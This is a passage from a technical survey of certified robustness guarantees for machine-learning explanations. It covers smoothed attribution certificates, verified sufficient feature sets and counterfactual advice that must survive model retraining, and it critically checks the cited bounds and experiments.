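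The formula also appears to be wrong. It gives the similarity when the change is at right angles to the map, but changes in other directions can lower it further. The couple's model provides a counterexample. Suppose an edit turns incomes of 3.01 and 2.99 into 2.99 and 3.01, and r is half the edit's length. The two balls then touch without overlapping, on opposite sides of the kink. The averaged gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their similarity is zero, although the formula gives a minimum of 0.45. A correct bound from the same argument is √(1 − a²/H²), which applies only when a is smaller than H. This requires the original formula to give a value above 0.71, and none of the reported values is that high. Wang and Kong attacked 10,000 digits 20 times each without breaking their bound, but these attacks tested only a sample of the possible changes.

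The corrected bound requires the two balls to share more than half their volume, which would be hard to achieve by adding more noise. For an ImageNet picture and an edit of length 0.5, the balls would need a radius of about 144, while Wang and Kong's largest was 3.5. Noise with the larger radius would typically change every colour value by more than a third of its full range.

### A verdict for each pixel

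Anani and colleagues object that a single number for the whole map doesn't show which pixels are reliable, and that a few unstable pixels can drag it down. Their pixel-level method borrows from certified segmentation, where a model labels every pixel as, for instance, road or car. It works as follows:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, with σ = 0.15.
2. Run the attribution method on each copy, and label the top K% of pixels 1 and the rest 0.
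3. For each pixel, test whether the true share of 1s, or of 0s, is above a threshold τ of 0.75.
4. Mark the pixel important if the 1s pass, unimportant if the 0s pass, and "abstain" if neither does.

Fixing the threshold gives every certified pixel the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(0.75), which is 0.10 here.

A 224 × 224-pixel picture needs 50,176 of these tests. If each had a 0.1% chance of certifying a pixel wrongly, the map could contain about 50 false certificates. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so the chance of even one false certificate in the whole map stays at 0.1%. By my calculation, a pixel needs at least 96 of the 100 votes with this correction, compared with 89 without it.

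*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) prefers Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict once many pixels have passed and takes almost no extra time.

The same arithmetic explains why Anani and colleagues could certify nothing when they raised τ to 0.95. If the true share were only 0.95, all 100 copies would still agree about 0.6% of the time, which is more than the permitted error. With the Bonferroni correction, a unanimous vote would need about 346 copies to pass.

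The guarantee is also slightly weaker than Anani and colleagues state. They say a certified pixel keeps its verdict throughout the radius, but the proof shows only that it keeps its majority. If a pixel wins 80% of the votes, an edit of length 0.10 could reduce its share to 57%. The pixel could not switch from important to unimportant, but a second run on the edited image would abstain because the share is below 75%. To stay above 75% after the edit, the pixel would need about 91% beforehand. Cohen and colleagues describe the same weakness in certified predictions, where an attacker can force abstentions without changing the winner.

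### Testing twelve attribution methods

Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet models: ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Two of the methods did not extend to the transformer. The researchers used 100 pictures that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 had classified with high confidence, so the results may be better than they would be for difficult pictures.

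To measure localisation, they arranged four pictures of different classes in a grid and asked what share of the pixels certified as important lay in the picture of the class being explained. Chance alone would give 25%. They computed each attribution at the input and at the network's final spatial layer, and enlarged the coarse map from that layer to fit the picture. The table shows the pattern for ResNet-18.

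| Attribution method | Pixels certified | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, at the input | More than any other method at the input | Nearly perfect at K = 10% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), at the input | Second to RISE | Nearly perfect at K = 10% |
| Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, at the input | Almost none | Good among the few certified pixels |
| GradCAM, at the final layer | Many more than at the input | Nearly perfect at K = 10% |
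| Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, at the final layer | The most of all | About chance |

RISE hides random parts of the picture and records how the output changes, while LRP passes the output score back through the layers. For most methods, the certified share fell as the radius rose from 0.10 to 0.17 and then to 0.22.

The last row is another case of the explanation that never changes, because plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation produce almost the same grid pattern for every picture at the final layer of these networks.

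The certified share can also mislead because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. If an attribution method ranked pixels at random and K were 10%, each pixel would miss the top group in 90% of the copies. With enough samples, the procedure would then certify every pixel as unimportant. The share certified as important is therefore worth reporting separately.

To test faithfulness, Anani and colleagues deleted the certified important pixels, highest-ranked first, and measured the model's confidence. At the input, deleting the pixels chosen by LRP and RISE reduced confidence fastest, and deleting GradCAM's had the least effect. At the final layer, most methods changed the prediction after the first deletion. But the uninformative grid patterns also caused a steep drop in confidence, probably because deleting pixels in a grid damages any picture. Taking the three measures together, Anani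 and colleagues favour RISE and LRP, and RISE also performed best on the transformer.

### How small the radius is

A 224 × 224 colour picture contains 150,528 values. Anani and colleagues do not state the range of these values, but if they run from 0 to 1, an edit of length 0.10 spread evenly over the picture changes each value by 0.10/√150,528, or about 0.00026. That is a fifteenth of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, which is too small to store. If values can change only in whole steps, the edit can change at most 650 of them by one step each, or 0.4% of the picture.

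The radii of 0.17 and 0.22 (for σ = 0.25 and 0.33) allow about 1,900 and 3,100 one-step changes. Levine and colleagues' radius of 0.03 allows 58. If Anani and colleagues added the noise after the usual ImageNet normalisation, which stretches the scale more than fourfold, their radius of 0.10 would allow about 33.

The attacks that motivated this work were much larger. Ghorbani and colleagues moved pixels by 8 brightness steps, which adds up to an edit of length 12 over a whole picture of this size. Even with a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies, certifying that length would take noise with σ above 3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that would obliterate the picture. The pixel certificates therefore cover very slight tampering, but not the edits that first showed explanations to be fragile.

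### What the vote describes

Since the certificate covers only the voted map, a hospital would have to show doctors that map instead of the original. The two can differ a lot, because noise with σ = 0.15 typically changes a value by about 38 brightness steps, and the total length of the noise is nearly 600 times the certified radius. The voted map shows what the network relies on in visibly grainy pictures. Averaging also blurs fine detail, and reducing each map to ones and zeros discards the size and sign of the scores.

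The certificate applies to one fixed model, so it no longer holds after retraining. Certifying the prediction requires a separate vote. The type of noise determines which changes the certificate covers. For circuits, Anani and colleagues randomly edit a dataset instead of an image. Related methods randomly drop features to keep a prediction stable as features are added to an explanation.

Computing time limits the number of votes. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet prediction with 100,000 noisy copies. Explaining a copy can take far more computation than classifying it. RISE uses 6,000 masked pictures for each map, so 100 votes require 600,000 runs of the network.

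### Guaranteeing that altered words show up

The attacks so far change the explanation but not the prediction. An attacker may instead change a few words to flip a text classifier's decision while the explanation still gives those words low scores. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) offers a guarantee against this for classifiers that already decide by vote. Such a classifier repeatedly keeps a random subset of the words, masks the others, and uses a base model to label the result. EnsembleSHAP scores each word by how often the base model predicted the winning label when that word was kept.

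The guarantee is that if an attacker changes the classifier's decision by altering at most T words, at least r of the altered words will be among the e highest-scoring words. With T = 3, e = 10 and r = 2, at least two of the altered words must appear in the top ten. An attacker can influence only the subsets that contain an altered word, so an attack that wins the vote tends to raise the scores of the altered words.

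This certificate doesn't guarantee that the explanation stays the same, and often the altered words can reach the top only if the explanation changes. It doesn't apply when the attack fails to change the decision, and it doesn't identify which of the ten words were altered. Wang and Jia also compute r from the original text, which someone examining a suspicious message would not have, so the certificate measures how well the method protects known texts.

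Wang and Jia tested EnsembleSHAP on film reviews and news articles, using 10,000 random subsets per text and 99% confidence. The share of altered words guaranteed to appear in the reported list rose as the list got longer and fell as the attacker changed more words. In an empirical test on film reviews, they planted trigger words that made the classifier err. EnsembleSHAP's top five words included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values. That comparison favours EnsembleSHAP, because Wang and Jia saved time by computing the Shapley values for the base model, which is a different classifier. EnsembleSHAP adds only about 0.03 seconds because it reuses votes that the classifier has already collected.

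## Feature sets proved sufficient for a prediction

A high attribution score, from EnsembleSHAP or any other method, doesn't show that the top features are enough to settle the prediction. Sufficient feature sets, or abductive explanations, come with a proof that they are. Let Ω be the set of allowed inputs around x. A set of features S is sufficient if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in Ω with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S,

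where f(x) is the predicted class. The features outside S are free.

Suppose a bank approves anyone who earns at least $50,000, and also anyone who has both five years of credit history and no missed payments. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, income alone is sufficient, because the bank would approve her whatever the other two features were. Her credit history and payment record are also sufficient together. Both sets are minimal, meaning that neither stays sufficient if any feature is removed. Only the income set is minimum, meaning that no sufficient set has fewer features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses the terms subset-minimal and cardinally minimal, which are harder to confuse.

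The guarantee also depends on how far the free features may move. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) lets them take any value in their range, so an explanation that fixes only income covers every applicant with that income. Most work on images instead lets each free feature move by at most ε from its present value. If ε is small enough, the prediction may stay the same with no features fixed, and the empty set is then sufficient. As ε grows, the set usually has to grow too. Leaving a pixel out of the set therefore means only that the prediction stays the same when that pixel and the other free ones each change by up to ε.

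### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard algorithm starts with every feature fixed, which is trivially sufficient. It then frees each feature in turn and uses a verifier to check whether any allowed change to the free features alters the prediction. If the verifier proves that none does, the feature stays free, but if it finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the feature again.

One pass through the features is enough to reach a minimal set. Later queries only let more features vary, so any counterexample that made the algorithm keep a feature fixed remains valid.

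The minimal set the algorithm returns depends on the order in which it tries to free the features. For the applicant above, suppose it tries income first. Her credit history and payment record still guarantee approval, so income stays free. The algorithm then has to keep the other two features fixed, and it returns them as the explanation. If it tries income last, it frees the other two and returns income alone.

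The algorithm can save time by checking each feature separately. *FAME* points out that if freeing one feature produces a counterexample, that counterexample remains valid however many others the algorithm frees later, so it can fix all such features at once. But it can't safely free all the features that pass the check. All three of the applicant's features would pass, and freeing them all could lead to a refusal.

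Finding a minimal set for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit takes up to 784 queries, each of which can take time exponential in the size of the network. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, earlier methods could guarantee minimal sets only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs.

### When the verifier runs out of time

For larger networks, the verifier needs a time limit. When a query times out, the usual response is to fix the feature, which keeps the set sufficient but can make it much too large. On a network with about 230,000 ReLUs and a limit of 60 seconds per query, the standard method found no counterexamples and returned an average of 452 pixels per digit, all of them included because the verifier timed out.

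*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* sorts features into invariant, counterfactual and unknown (described in the opening section). It lets the unknown features vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The final explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown features, and fixing all of them guarantees the prediction.

| Network and images | ε | Standard set | Time | Set with unknowns left free | Time |
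|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 ReLUs, digits | 0.25 | 248 unknown | 45 minutes | 160 counterfactual, 94 unknown | 10 minutes |
| 24,600 ReLUs, photographs | 8/255 | 461 unknown | 2.5 hours | 210 counterfactual, 252 unknown | 19 minutes |
| 230,000 ReLUs, digits | 0.25 | 452 unknown | 4.0 hours | 207 counterfactual, 249 unknown | 74 minutes |
| 230,000 ReLUs, photographs | 16/255 | 731 unknown | 7.1 hours | 467 counterfactual, 266 unknown | 1.8 hours |

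These are averages over ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one. Both networks were trained to make their predictions easier to verify, so ordinary networks of the same size would probably take longer.

A feature labeled "counterfactual" can still be unnecessary. In a small example with nine features from breast-cancer data, the standard method proved that feature 8 could vary along with features 1 to 5, and returned features 6, 7 and 9. The new method left feature 7 free after a timeout, found a counterexample for feature 8, and returned features 6, 7, 8 and 9. The standard run shows that feature 8 is unnecessary once 6, 7 and 9 are fixed, so the larger set is sufficient but not minimal. The larger set also seems to break the paper's definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to free any more features.

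The paper's algorithm, FaVeX, also takes three shortcuts. It tests batches of features by binary search, then switches to testing them one at a time once a single feature fails. It reuses the case splits from the verifier's previous query. When looking for a counterexample, it starts from the most promising point in the previous search and varies only the newly freed feature. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs and ε = 0.1, these shortcuts cut the average time from 477 seconds to 30, though the explanations still contained 287 pixels on average. Most of the saving came from the narrower search for counterexamples, and reusing case splits didn't help on the larger networks.

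### Freeing features in batches

*FAME* frees many features at once by bounding their combined effect on the prediction. For each rival class, linear bounds on the network give the lead that the predicted class is guaranteed to have before any features change, and the most that each feature could reduce that lead. If the reductions for a group of features add up to no more than the lead over every rival class, the algorithm can safely free the whole group.

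Suppose the budgets against two rival classes are 10 and 20, and freeing each of three features uses (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of those budgets. The algorithm compares the larger of each feature's two budget shares and starts with the smallest. The order is the third feature at 30%, the first at 40% and the second at 70%. Freeing the third and first uses 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing the second feature too would raise the total against the first rival to 12, which is over budget, so that feature stays fixed for now.

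When many features can vary, the bounds are loose and the budgets may be useless. FAME therefore computes them assuming that only a limited number of features change, frees the features it can, and repeats the computation.

On a convolutional network for traffic signs, with ε = 0.01, FAME took 7.4 seconds and returned an average of 322 pixels. VeriX+, the leading earlier tool, took 185 seconds and returned 338. VeriX+ aims for minimal sets, from which no pixel can be removed without losing the guarantee, whereas FAME's sets are minimal only relative to its loose bounds. FAME's sets can still be smaller because a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest one possible. On digits, with ε = 0.05, FAME reduced the average from 160 pixels to 122, and running VeriX+ on the result reduced it to 114. But on a fully connected network for traffic signs, FAME returned 333 pixels and VeriX+ returned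 313.

FAME also produced explanations for a small residual network that classifies 1,024-pixel photographs, where the exact methods timed out or ran out of memory. With ε = 2/255, a single round freed between five and six pixels on average, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The paper reports only 241 for the full procedure, which is odd because the extra steps should only free more. Even with 476 pixels free, the explanation contains more than half the picture, so the proof is valid but reveals little about which parts of the picture the network relied on.

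### Revealing more of the input

A different guarantee, which doesn't need a verifier, comes from hiding features and then revealing them. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that classifies a picture of a goldfish correctly with 99% confidence. Given only the quarter of the picture that SHAP ranks highest, it still predicts "goldfish", with 96% confidence. Revealing one more patch changes the prediction to "axolotl", a kind of salamander.

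An explanation is incrementally stable with radius r if revealing any set of up to r more features leaves the prediction unchanged. The revealed features take their true values, so this guarantee covers far fewer inputs than an abductive explanation, whose free features may take any allowed value. There are still too many combinations to check. If 16 of 64 patches are visible, the other 48 have about 281 trillion subsets that could be revealed.

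Xue and colleagues replace the classifier with its average over copies of the input in which each feature survives with probability λ. Revealing a feature affects only the copies in which it survives, so it changes the probability of any class by at most λ. The gap between the two most likely classes can therefore shrink by at most 2λ for each revealed feature, which gives

r = (probability of the top class − probability of the second) / 2λ.

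If the gap is 0.8 and λ is 1/8, r is 3.2, so the prediction doesn't change when any three patches are added. Because the gap can't exceed 1, a λ of 1/8 can certify at most four patches, and certifying even one requires λ to be at most 1/2.

Like the noise-based certificates in the previous section, this one applies to a smoothed model, but it has no sampling error. The proof doesn't require features to be hidden independently of each other, so Xue and colleagues use 64 linked patterns of hidden features, with each feature visible in exactly a fraction λ of them, and compute the average exactly.

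However, the classifier receives very little of the input. With 16 patches visible and λ = 1/8, each copy contains only two of them on average. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, especially for ResNet-50. The certified radii were also conservative. When Xue and colleagues attacked 250 explanations instead of certifying them, the predictions often stayed the same even after changes to as much as half of the input.

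### Estimating how often the prediction holds

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* relaxes this "hard" stability to "soft" stability. It estimates the stability rate, the share of additions of up to r features that preserve the prediction, rather than requiring that all of them do. The estimate needs no smoothing and works with any classifier.

In each of N trials, the algorithm draws a number k between 0 and r, reveals k hidden features chosen at random and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The probability of each k is proportional to the number of ways to choose k hidden features, so every combination of up to r hidden features is equally likely. The algorithm then reports the share of trials in which the prediction stayed the same.

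For yes-or-no outcomes, the Hoeffding bound used earlier for invariance scores becomes 2 exp(−2Nt²), where t is the error in the estimated rate. Setting this to δ, the permitted chance of error, and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2t².

For t = δ = 0.1, this is 149.8, so 150 trials are enough. Reducing both to 0.01 raises the number to 26,492. The number of trials needed doesn't depend on the number of features or the size of the network.

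The paper also offers a sampled version of hard stability. If 22 trials all preserve the prediction, that is enough to say with 90% confidence that at most 10% of additions change it. Like the auditor's clean test in the opening section, this doesn't establish hard stability in the original sense, which allows no exceptions.

A high stability rate also does not rule out an easy way to break the explanation. The experiments divide each picture into 196 patches and show the top 49, leaving 147 hidden. There are 529,544 ways to reveal up to three of these, and 98% of them involve exactly three. Suppose revealing any single patch changed the prediction, but revealing two or three never did. The stability rate for r = 3 would still be 99.97%. The paper mentions a more cautious alternative that measures the rate separately for one, two and three additions and reports the lowest, which would be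 zero in this case.

The vision experiments used 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a vision transformer and two ResNets, and the language experiments used 10,653 tweets with RoBERTa, a language model. On the pictures, explanations from SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, had higher stability rates than gradient-based ones, and all of them did better than randomly chosen patches. On the tweets, the methods had similar stability rates.

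The sampled, or soft, guarantees remained informative for large additions, including some of 100 patches, while the earlier hard guarantees ended at a radius of 1/2λ. For small additions to tweets, the hard guarantees were sometimes competitive, but only with λ = 1/8. The paper concludes that its certificates are stronger, but the curves it compares measure different things. The hard curve shows the share of inputs for which no addition can change the prediction, while the soft curve shows the share of additions that leave the prediction unchanged. Against someone who can choose the patches, a hard guarantee for three patches gives more protection than a soft one.

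Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 1/2, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy, most clearly for the ResNets. A theorem supports this result. It bounds the share of additions that change the prediction, and smoothing multiplies that bound by λ, although the actual share may not fall by as much.

### When the reason switches

Kwiatkowska and Zhang present sufficient sets as a way to keep the explanation the same when the input changes slightly, but these sets guarantee only that the prediction stays the same. For example, when x₁ and x₂ are both true, {x₁} and {x₂} are each sufficient for the rule "x₁ or x₂". Both sets are minimal and minimum, so even a method that must return the smallest set can switch from one to the other and still be correct.

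Even a tiny edit can cause the switch. Suppose a bank approves a couple if either partner earns at least $25,000, and the partners earn $30,000 and $29,900. FaVeX calculates how much of the decision's lead is sure to remain when each feature varies alone, and first tries to free the feature that leaves the most. If the bounds are exact and either income may fall to zero, varying the first income leaves a lead of $4,900 and varying the second leaves $5,000. FaVeX therefore frees the second income and reports the first as the reason. If a correction adds $200 to the second income, varying the first leaves $5,100, so FaVeX frees the first and reports the second. The gradient also switched after this correction, but both of FaVeX's reasons come with a proof.

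The order also matters a great deal in real networks. On traffic signs, with a network of 20 ReLUs and ε = 0.05, explanations averaged 737 pixels with the order used by VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, and 352 pixels with FaVeX's order on the same images.

The old explanation often remains correct after an edit to the input. Suppose the listed features stay the same and no free feature moves by more than r, where r is less than ε. Every input within ε − r of the new one is within ε of the old one, so the listed features are still sufficient for changes of up to ε − r. If the original guarantee covers every value of the free features, it doesn't shrink. But if the edit changes a listed feature, the old proof no longer applies.

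A bank could therefore check whether the previous set is still sufficient before looking for a new one. This would prevent unnecessary switches, but two couples with identical finances could get different reasons because their earlier applications differed. Testing features in the same order for everyone avoids that problem, and also lets the bank choose which reasons people hear. If the algorithm always tries to free gender first, gender will appear in an explanation only when every sufficient set contains it.

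### Reporting every minimal set

Listing all the minimal sets would remove the arbitrary choice. The couple would get both {first income} and {second income} before and after the $200 correction. The list would still change if the second income fell below $25,000, and it should, because that income would no longer be enough for approval.

Listing every minimal set is difficult because there can be so many. Suppose a bank checks 20 yes-or-no conditions and approves anyone who meets at least ten. For an applicant who meets all 20, any ten form a minimal set, so there are 184,756 explanations. FaVeX took 21 seconds to find one set for a digit on its smallest network, and at that rate finding all 184,756 would take about 45 days. Proving that the list is complete would also require a verifier that never times out.

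*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) treats the potentially exponential number of explanations as a defect of the usual definition. It uses known constraints between features and counts two feature sets as equivalent if they apply to the same possible inputs. This helps when one feature determines another. It wouldn't merge the couple's two explanations, because in many couples only one partner earns enough.

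A summary of the minimal sufficient sets would be shorter than a full list. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025), which studies explanations in formal logic, calls an element necessary if it belongs to every minimal explanation and relevant if it belongs to at least one. For a classifier, a feature is necessary exactly when changing it, with the others fixed, can change the prediction. Otherwise, the other features together are sufficient, and some minimal set within them omits it. Finding the necessary features therefore takes one query per feature, in any order. Finding the relevant ones is harder because the algorithm may have to search many combinations.

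The summary also loses information. For the applicant who meets all 20 conditions, every condition is relevant and none is necessary, whether the bank requires ten of them or only one.

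## Counterfactual advice that must survive a model update

A bank refuses a customer a loan and tells her that it would have approved her if her salary had been $6,000 higher. She gets the raise and applies again, but the bank has since retrained its model, and the new model refuses her. Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* and warn that the bank could be legally liable. Such failures happen easily because ordinary counterfactual methods look for the smallest change that reverses the decision. That change puts the customer just across the model's decision boundary, where a slight shift in the boundary can invalidate the advice.

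The bank's new model may well generate different advice for the same customer. That does no harm as long as the old advice still works, so the distance between old and new explanations doesn't matter here. A counterfactual x′ is valid if the current model approves it, and it survives an update if the new model approves it too. A certificate proves that x′ survives an update to any model in some set M. No advice can survive every possible update, because the new model might reject every applicant. Someone therefore has to specify which models M contains or, if the guarantee is a probability, how likely each model is.

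### Replacing weights with intervals

In *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues let M contain every model with the same architecture whose weights each differ from the current ones by at most δ. Each weight becomes an interval, and so does the output for x′. The advice is Δ-robust (Δ is the paper's name for the set of updates) if even the lower end of the output interval means approval.

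The paper's smallest example is a logistic model with two features. It approves an applicant when the score −x₁ + x₂ is at least zero, which corresponds to a probability of at least 0.5. An applicant at [0.7, 0.5] scores −0.2. Raising the second feature to 0.7 lifts the score to zero, just enough for approval. With δ = 0.1, the first weight can range from −1.1 to −0.9 and the second from 0.9 to 1.1.

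| Input | Score now | Lowest score | Highest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.7, 0.5], the applicant | −0.2 | −0.32 | −0.08 | Every model refuses |
| [0.7, 0.7] | 0 | −0.14 | 0.14 | Some models refuse |
| [0.7, 0.86] | 0.16 | 0.004 | 0.316 | Every model approves |

The advice [0.7, 0.7] fails, and [0.7, 0.86] passes. A stricter definition also requires every model in the set to reject the original application, as they all do here. Otherwise, an updated model might approve the applicant even if she changed nothing.

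The robust advice is an increase of 0.36 instead of 0.2. In general, the second feature has to reach 0.7(1 + δ)/(1 − δ). If features run from 0 to 1, as they do in the paper's experiments, the required value exceeds 1 once δ is above about 0.18, so no change to the second feature alone is robust.

Finding the worst weights is harder for a neural network because the weights also determine which ReLUs are on. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU is on. Simple interval arithmetic can treat two uses of the same unit as independent, as the gradient certificates did. The program avoids this error by giving each unit a single value.

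The bank also has to find advice that passes the test. It can start with an ordinary counterfactual and search farther away until one passes, but it can run out of attempts. The paper's RNCE method looks for the nearest training record that every model in the set approves, and always finds one if the data contain one. It can then move the advice back towards the applicant's record in small steps for as long as the test still passes. Jiang, Lan and colleagues' method keeps a list of models. It finds the closest advice that every model on the list approves, adds the model in M that gives that advice the lowest score, and repeats until even the lowest-scoring model approves. To keep the advice realistic, it searches only among mixtures of the applicant's record and nearby robust training records.

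All of these methods need a value for δ. A bank that only fine-tunes its model can measure how far the weights moved in earlier updates. In the experiments of Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, this distance ranged from 0 to about 0.3, depending on the dataset and the amount of new data. Retraining from scratch can move the weights arbitrarily far, so for this case they raised δ until all the advice for a set of validation cases survived several retrained models. The δ they needed was small, about the distance the weights moved when fine-tuning on 2% of the new data. A retrained model can lie far outside a box of that size, so δ is then a safety margin tuned by experiment, and the proof doesn't cover the retrained models used to tune it.

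### Checking every model, or only a sample

Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* that it is hard in general to decide exactly whether the box of allowed weights contains both a network that approves x′ and one that refuses it. The problem is in NP because anyone given two such networks can confirm the answer by running each once.

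A translation from 3-SAT shows that the problem is among the hardest in NP. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula. In the translation, the input is fixed and certain weights stand for the formula's variables. One part of the network turns these weights into values near 0 or 1, another blocks approval if any value falls in between, and a third evaluates the formula. The original network refuses the input, and the box contains a network that approves it exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A polynomial-time method for checking robustness exactly would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which is possible only if P = NP.

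This result concerns the worst case, and small networks are often manageable. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that solvers for mixed-integer programs have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. Logistic models need no search, because the sign of each input determines which end of its weight's interval is worse.

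For larger networks, Marzari and colleagues propose APΔS, which applies the auditor's clean test from the opening section to random models instead of random edits. It draws 1,378 networks at random from the box and runs each on x′. If all of them approve, the bank can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.5% of the networks in the box would reject x′. If more than 0.5% did, the chance of drawing 1,378 approvals in a row would be less than 0.995^1,378, or about 0.1%.

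Most models in the box may lower a score far less than the worst one does. Suppose a linear model has 100 weights, every input equals 1, and each weight can move by 0.1. The worst combination of changes lowers the score by 10. But in random combinations most of the changes cancel out, and 99.5% of them lower the score by less than about 1.5. Advice with a margin of 2 would usually pass the sampled test, although some models in the box would put the score far below the threshold. The sampled guarantee is more useful if updates resemble random draws from the box, but it could be badly misleading if training pushes many weights in the same direction.

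The stated confidence also applies only to a single test. A program that tests one piece of advice after another and stops at the first to pass is more likely to accept one by luck. Testing the chosen advice again on a fresh sample avoids this problem.

Marzari and colleagues trained networks on half of each of four datasets, generated 50 pieces of advice per dataset, and retrained on all the data. Retraining changed the weights by much more than the certificates covered. On a credit dataset, the exact method had certified its advice for weight changes of up to 0.05, but the largest was 1.28. All of the exact method's advice still survived on every dataset. All of the advice from APΔS survived on three datasets, and 94% survived on the credit data. The APΔS advice also required smaller changes to the input, averaging 0.077 on diabetes data, compared with 0.212 for the exact method. Marzari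 and colleagues conclude that worst-case guarantees may be too strict in practice, but they tested the advice for each dataset on only one retrained network.

### Eight kinds of model change

Kostrzewa and Zięba ran a much broader test in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, using four datasets: breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality, and HELOC (applications for home-equity credit). For each dataset, they trained five base networks from different random starting weights. For each base network, they made eight kinds of changed model, with 25 of each kind, for a total of 1,000 changed models per dataset. None of the methods had access to these models when generating or tuning its advice.

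| Kind of change | How the new models differ | Test predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Trained on a random resample of the training data | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Different width or depth | 4.69% |
| New initialisation | Different random starting weights | 4.57% |
| Label update | 1% to 10% of training labels flipped | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Different optimiser, learning rate or weight decay | 3.10% |
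| Data addition | New records added | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | 1% to 10% of records removed | 1.87% |
| Bounded weight change | Each weight moved by at most 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.95% |

Interval certificates cover the kind of change in the last row, which is the mildest. Bootstrap retraining changed about five times as many predictions.

The benchmark compares RNCE, APΔS and four other robust methods with two baselines that don't account for model change. ROAR fits a linear model to the network around the applicant and guards against the worst small change in its coefficients. RBR guards against shifts in the distribution of the data. RobX checks that the current model still approves the advice after random changes to it, and moves the advice towards a training record that passes this check. BetaRCE trains a sample of alternative models and counts how many approve the advice. One baseline, the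 standard method of Wachter and colleagues, uses gradient steps to look for a close counterfactual. The other returns the nearest training record that the model approves.

On the breast cancer data, 94% of the advice from APΔS survived bounded weight changes, but only 11% survived a new initialisation and 16% a new architecture. The 94% is below the method's 99.5% target, probably because some of the test changes exceeded its radius. Kostrzewa and Zięba had set the radius to about 0.0075, based on small updates to the network, while the test moved weights by up to 0.05. The drop to 11% is consistent with the certificate, since networks with new starting weights lie far outside the box.

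A larger box would not have solved the problem. When Kostrzewa and Zięba measured the radius from independently initialised networks, it came to at least 0.62 on the breast cancer data, more than 80 times as large. With that radius, APΔS found no advice for any of the 15 cases they tried, and the same happened on the diabetes data. This is partly because distance between weights is a poor measure of how differently two networks behave. If two hidden units swap places along with their connections, the network computes the same function, but its list of weights may change a lot. Two networks trained from different starting points can therefore make similar predictions with very different weights. A box large enough to contain both also contains many networks that nobody would deploy, and the advice has to hold for nearly all of them too.

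RNCE's certificate covers an even smaller box, with a radius of 0.005, yet at least 95% of its advice survived every kind of change on every dataset. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to the way they retrained the models and say that other retraining could invalidate much of the advice without contradicting the certificate. On the breast cancer data, the nearest-record baseline's advice survived 94.8% of the time, so most of RNCE's 98.5% survival rate probably comes from recommending real records of the favourable class. On the other three datasets, RNCE's survival rate was 12 to 17 percentage points higher than the baseline's. The interval test therefore seems to be a good way to find records well inside the approved region, even for updates that the certificate doesn't cover.

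### The price in distance

The next table gives the share of valid advice that survived, averaged over all eight kinds of change, and then the average size of the recommended change. This size is in units of each feature's typical spread in the training data, so 0.95 means features move by nearly one typical spread on average.

| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
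| Wachter (baseline) | 67.8%, 1.16 | 58.6%, 0.45 | 60.2%, 0.31 | 52.1%, 0.44 |
| Nearest record (baseline) | 94.8%, 1.55 | 85.9%, 1.20 | 82.0%, 0.72 | 83.1%, 0.86 |
| APΔS | 58.5%, 0.69 | 83.5%, 0.28 | 95.7%, 0.24 | 94.7%, 0.36 |
| RBR | 77.1%, 1.10 | 81.7%, 0.54 | 76.5%, 0.33 | 66.8%, 0.49 |
| ROAR | 94.9%, 1.23 | 93.2%, 1.31 | 93.1%, 0.41 | 92.7%, 0.48 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0%, 1.86 | 99.3%, 1.13 | 97.1%, 0.53 | 97.8%, 0.92 |
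| RNCE | 98.5%, 1.57 | 97.9%, 1.34 | 98.9%, 0.86 | 99.2%, 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9%, 1.92 | 100.0%, 1.36 | 99.9%, 0.80 | 100.0%, 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0%, 2.62 | 100.0%, 2.32 | 100.0%, 1.30 | 100.0%, 1.37 |

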